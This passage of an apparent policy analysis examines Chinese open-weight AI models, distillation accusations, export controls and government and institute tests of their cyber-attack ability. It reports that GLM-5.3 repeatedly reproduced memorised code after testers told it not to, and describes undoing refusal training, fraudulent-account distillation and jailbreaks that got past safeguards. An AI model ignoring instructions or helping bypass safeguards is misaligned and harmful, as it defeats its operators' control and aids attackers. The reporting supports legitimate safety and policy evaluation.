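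Open release also does not supply Chinese labs with the chips they need for training. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours tighter controls, cites an estimate that the United States and its partners can make 35 to 38 times as many advanced logic chips as China, after adjusting for quality. The gap in the chips that labs can use is smaller because, according to the committee, Chinese companies buy some Nvidia chips legally, rent others in Southeast Asia and get more through smugglers.

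### The accusations of copying

American labs say that part of China's progress came from distilling the labs' models, which means training another model to imitate their answers. Distillation is ordinary practice when the model's owner agrees, and DeepSeek itself distilled R1 into smaller models. But OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using outputs to build competing models.

OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning, and that R1's reasoning structures and phrases resembled those of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google also reported attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning, though not only from China.

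DeepSeek's researchers had denied part of this in 2025, during the peer review of their R1 paper for Nature. They said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model, like most, had been trained on AI-generated text from the web. That would explain some similar phrasing. Their response doesn't address Anthropic's later, much more specific charge about fake accounts.

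Even if the charges are true, they don't show how much the copying helped. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 80 billion tokens, less than 1% of the tens of trillions used in a large training run. But labs use such data late in training, when a small amount of good reasoning can improve a model a lot. The committee's claim that China could not have a competitive AI industry without stolen capabilities and Western hardware goes well beyond this evidence. Still, a lab that relies on distillation needs a better model to copy, so the method is more useful for staying close to the leaders than for overtaking them.

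The committee wants the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on all three companies, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions on foreign models built with stolen American technology. Sanctions could deter American businesses from using the models, but they could not withdraw weights that have already been released.

### The American response and the Global South

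In July 2025, a month before the Opinions, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for leading American open models, partly because they could become global standards. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, and Meta and Nvidia released new open models in the summer of 2026.

There is demand for American open models. Lambert and Brand compared large models with others of similar size and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had far fewer than expected. China's lead may therefore be partly due to American companies releasing few good open models.

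Open models appeal to poorer countries mainly because of price and control. A local company can adapt an open model to its own language and keep its data at home, and no foreign supplier can switch the model off. Access to closed American models is less dependable. In the summer of 2026, a US export restriction briefly cut off overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Singapore, which is rich but also worries about depending on others, chose Qwen3 as the base for its national language model.

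The largest open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Users without it must choose a smaller model or rent cloud computing, and Huawei already sells DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere on the continent. Those customers rely on a Chinese supplier for what the Opinions call an "international public good." Most of the evidence here is deals and marketing, and there are few figures on how much people in these countries use the models.

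The export controls proposed in October made foreign users nervous. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) seems to overstate the risk when it warns that a halt to new releases could be "even more devastating" for start-ups and research institutions abroad than for China's own industry. Existing copies would keep working, and a company that reaches DeepSeek through OpenRouter could change models in an afternoon. Developers who have built on the weights would have more trouble, since they would have to repeat their adaptation and testing on another model or let their products fall behind. Researchers would lose their best source of new, capable models whose weights they can study.

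### Chinese influence, or cheap models for everyone

Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese technology might view China more favorably and send its cloud companies more business. Habit could matter as much, since Hugging Face's August report calls Qwen part of the "default workflow" for developers choosing a model to adapt, and defaults are hard to change. Cheap open models also put pressure on American prices, and could turn the best American models into what Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) calls "expensive niche products". That would hurt companies that need high prices to pay for their next models.

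The argument that users gain the most from open release is economic. Buyers can choose who hosts an open-weight model, so competition between hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of running it, and customers keep most of the benefit. China receives neither data nor revenue from copies run on American servers.

So far the evidence suggests that open release benefits users more than it benefits China. It probably does give China influence, but how much depends on what comes with the model. A start-up that runs Qwen on an American cloud owes Alibaba nothing and can quickly switch to another model. A government that bought DeepSeek through a long Huawei contract, with its records and staff training tied to Huawei's cloud, would find it much harder to leave.

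## What does open release mean for safety?

Developers of closed models protect them in two ways. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they surround it with software that screens conversations and helps them block abusive users. The screening software stays on the developer's servers when the weights go out. The training to refuse travels with the weights, but anyone who holds them can undo it with further training or by editing the numbers directly. Because the developer can't recall or monitor the copies either, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

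A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse. This probably works better for biology than for hacking. Most users would never notice if a lab excluded papers on dangerous pathogens, but a model that can find software flaws to fix them can also find them for an attacker.

### What openness offers in return

Openness has safety benefits too. Researchers who hold the weights can study a model's internal workings and repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same model. UK AISI does some of its safety research this way. Outsiders can also test an open model without the developer's permission. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

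But scrutiny helps less with models than with ordinary open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the maintainers can fix it and most users will install the fix. A lab can publish a safer model, but a criminal will keep the old one. Weights are also much harder to inspect than code. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. The committee wants American alternatives, so it has a reason to stress the risk, but the same difficulty applies to models from any country.

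Defenders also benefit from open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after safeguards stopped leading American models from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws.

One argument for open release is that it spreads power. If a few companies hold all the strongest models, they and their governments decide who may use them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a national version of this argument from Chinese legal scholars. They argue that a closed domestic model keeps data inside China, but its owner can still cut off the service, so users have full control only if they have the weights. Hardware costs limit how widely open release spreads this power, at least for the largest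 models.

### The July tests of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted at the time.

The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The top US models achieved it on an average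 of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. One success in ten is weak evidence about the true success rate, which could be below 1% or above 40%. If it is 10%, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). However, the simulation had no defenders, and on a real network failed attempts might alert them.

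To measure the full ability of the US models, the evaluators switched off outer safeguards that the public can't normally disable. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. So a criminal might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses or reports the request.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak cyber results. A lab can't train on answers it never receives, so this would make sense if American safeguards block most answers about building attacks.

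### How the gap has changed

CAISI's earlier evaluations of Chinese models found larger weaknesses. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), compared with 8% for the US models. Two months later, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks and mathematics. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading US models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

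CAISI compares models over time by combining many tests into one score. An extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. A model's lag is the time since US models had the same score. By this method, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched the cyber ability of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025.

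GLM-5.2's safeguards were also better than those of earlier Chinese models. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack without any stated bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were accurate.

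### Why the results for GLM differ

eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* discusses claims that GLM-5.2 had reached parity with leading US models on cyber benchmarks. CAISI's results do not support that as a general claim. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Part of the explanation is that finding a flaw and building a working attack are different skills. For example, Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3, which followed in August, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, but trailed both on ExploitBench. Someone who looked only at the CyberGym score would conclude that the gap had closed.

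The test set-up can matter even more. Japan's AI Safety Institute first gave GLM-5.3 an average of 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below the older GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The logs contained no submission for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings that control how the test software handles the model's reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34.

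| Model | Tester | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's institute, original settings | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's institute, revised settings | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's institute, original settings | 4% |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's institute, revised settings | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, best of three attempts | 61% |

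A low score may therefore mean only that the tester used the wrong settings, and attackers can try others. A high score may also be misleading, because ExploitBench uses published vulnerabilities whose solutions a model may have seen in training, and because a test of V8 alone leaves out Chrome's other defences.

The July finding that Chinese open models were far behind was soon out of date. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven tasks in the Japanese test, at an estimated cost of about $17 per task. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests,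 against 14% for Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the leading US systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and found a somewhat larger gap.

The security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to. This problem matters for ordinary users as well as victims of hacking, and a test that checks only whether the final answer is right would miss it.

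### How far Chinese rules reach

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments sets a minimum refusal rate of 95% on a set of questions the model should not answer. It mostly covers political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights. Lawfare similarly describes Chinese AI regulation as strict but focused on information control.

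These rules apply to a Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on downloaded weights, but not to someone who downloads the same weights and runs them in Brazil. The rules may still have some effect abroad, since developers train some political censorship into the weights, but a model that refuses questions about Chinese politics can still help with a cyberattack.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and China's computer emergency response centre published in September 2025, addresses the risks of open release more directly. It warns that defects in an open base model can spread to the products built on it, and that open release makes it easier for criminals to train malicious models. It also covers knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control over AI. But the framework is guidance, and it sets no capability level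 above which developers must keep a model's weights private. It suggests grading risk partly by the scale of use, which the developer of an open model can't measure.

Testing before release is largely up to the labs, and what they publish varies. Z.ai reported no results on cyber ability or safeguards for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek included a safety assessment in its Nature paper on R1, which appeared about eight months after the weights. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate and acknowledged that further training could remove its protections.

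Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. It withheld the weights for two weeks to do safety work and gave selected security partners early access. That is better than releasing the model immediately, but two weeks is a short time to fix software that thousands of organisations use. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with OpenAI and Anthropic's lasting ones, which require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models.

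### What would make Beijing stop?

Webster doubts the popular guess that the Communist Party will close open models once dissidents can use them to organise. People in China get online through layers of identity checks and surveillance, so anyone who used a model to reach a large audience would probably be traceable. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests are a more plausible reason to close open models, and that a demonstration of AI-assisted work on a biological weapon could be another. Even then, officials might require filtered training data or stronger refusals instead of a ban.

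Other analysts expected a change sooner. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen in July that Beijing might decide that open models were too dangerous to release as their abilities approached those of Mythos. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggested the same month that limits might now be necessary. Lawfare expects the pressure to come when hackers embarrass the Party by using a Chinese model in attacks.

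GLM-5.3 was a fairly good test of these predictions. Z.ai published the weights of a model that came close to Mythos in at least one set of attack tests, and the government did not stop the release. Cyber ability at that level is evidently not enough on its own to make the government intervene. A serious attack on China using a Chinese model might be enough, and so might an international scandal.

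A senior engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that officials have reason to stay calm because few people have enough computing power to threaten China with openly released models, and the United States, which has enough, already has better models. This argument is more convincing about governments than about criminals, who can rent computers and may need only one successful attack. Webster adds that American labs will probably encounter new dangers first, which gives Beijing time to react. Beijing will have less time as Chinese labs catch up.

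### Do export controls address misuse?

The regulatory change that analysts expected came in October as Announcement No. 48, but it mainly concerns the transfer of technology abroad. Its general tests for large models are compute, size and rank. A smaller model trained for hacking could stay below all three thresholds, even though a huge model with no unusual dangers would need a licence. The proposed ban on technology for generating malicious code addresses this risk more directly, but it is unclear whether officials would apply it to a general model that is also good at cyberattacks.

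The automatic licence offered for open release has no published safety test. If the ministry grants it more or less automatically when a developer files for it, officials will know that a release is coming but not necessarily what the model can do. GLM-5.3 is already public and will remain available whatever the final rules are.

Chinese scholars have proposed rules that would deal with misuse more directly. At a court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested export controls and a security assessment for frontier open-source technology, with little or no open release of the most sensitive technology. Huang Li wants to bar developers from publishing weights that would help people make biological or chemical weapons or find system vulnerabilities. Read strictly, Huang's rule would keep developers from publishing the weights of most good coding models, so it would need a threshold.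 The results for GLM-5.3 show how much a threshold would depend on the test settings.

The licence could still improve safety if the ministry asked for test results and delayed the riskiest releases. A few months' delay would give defenders with access to stronger closed models time to find and fix flaws before attackers got the weights.
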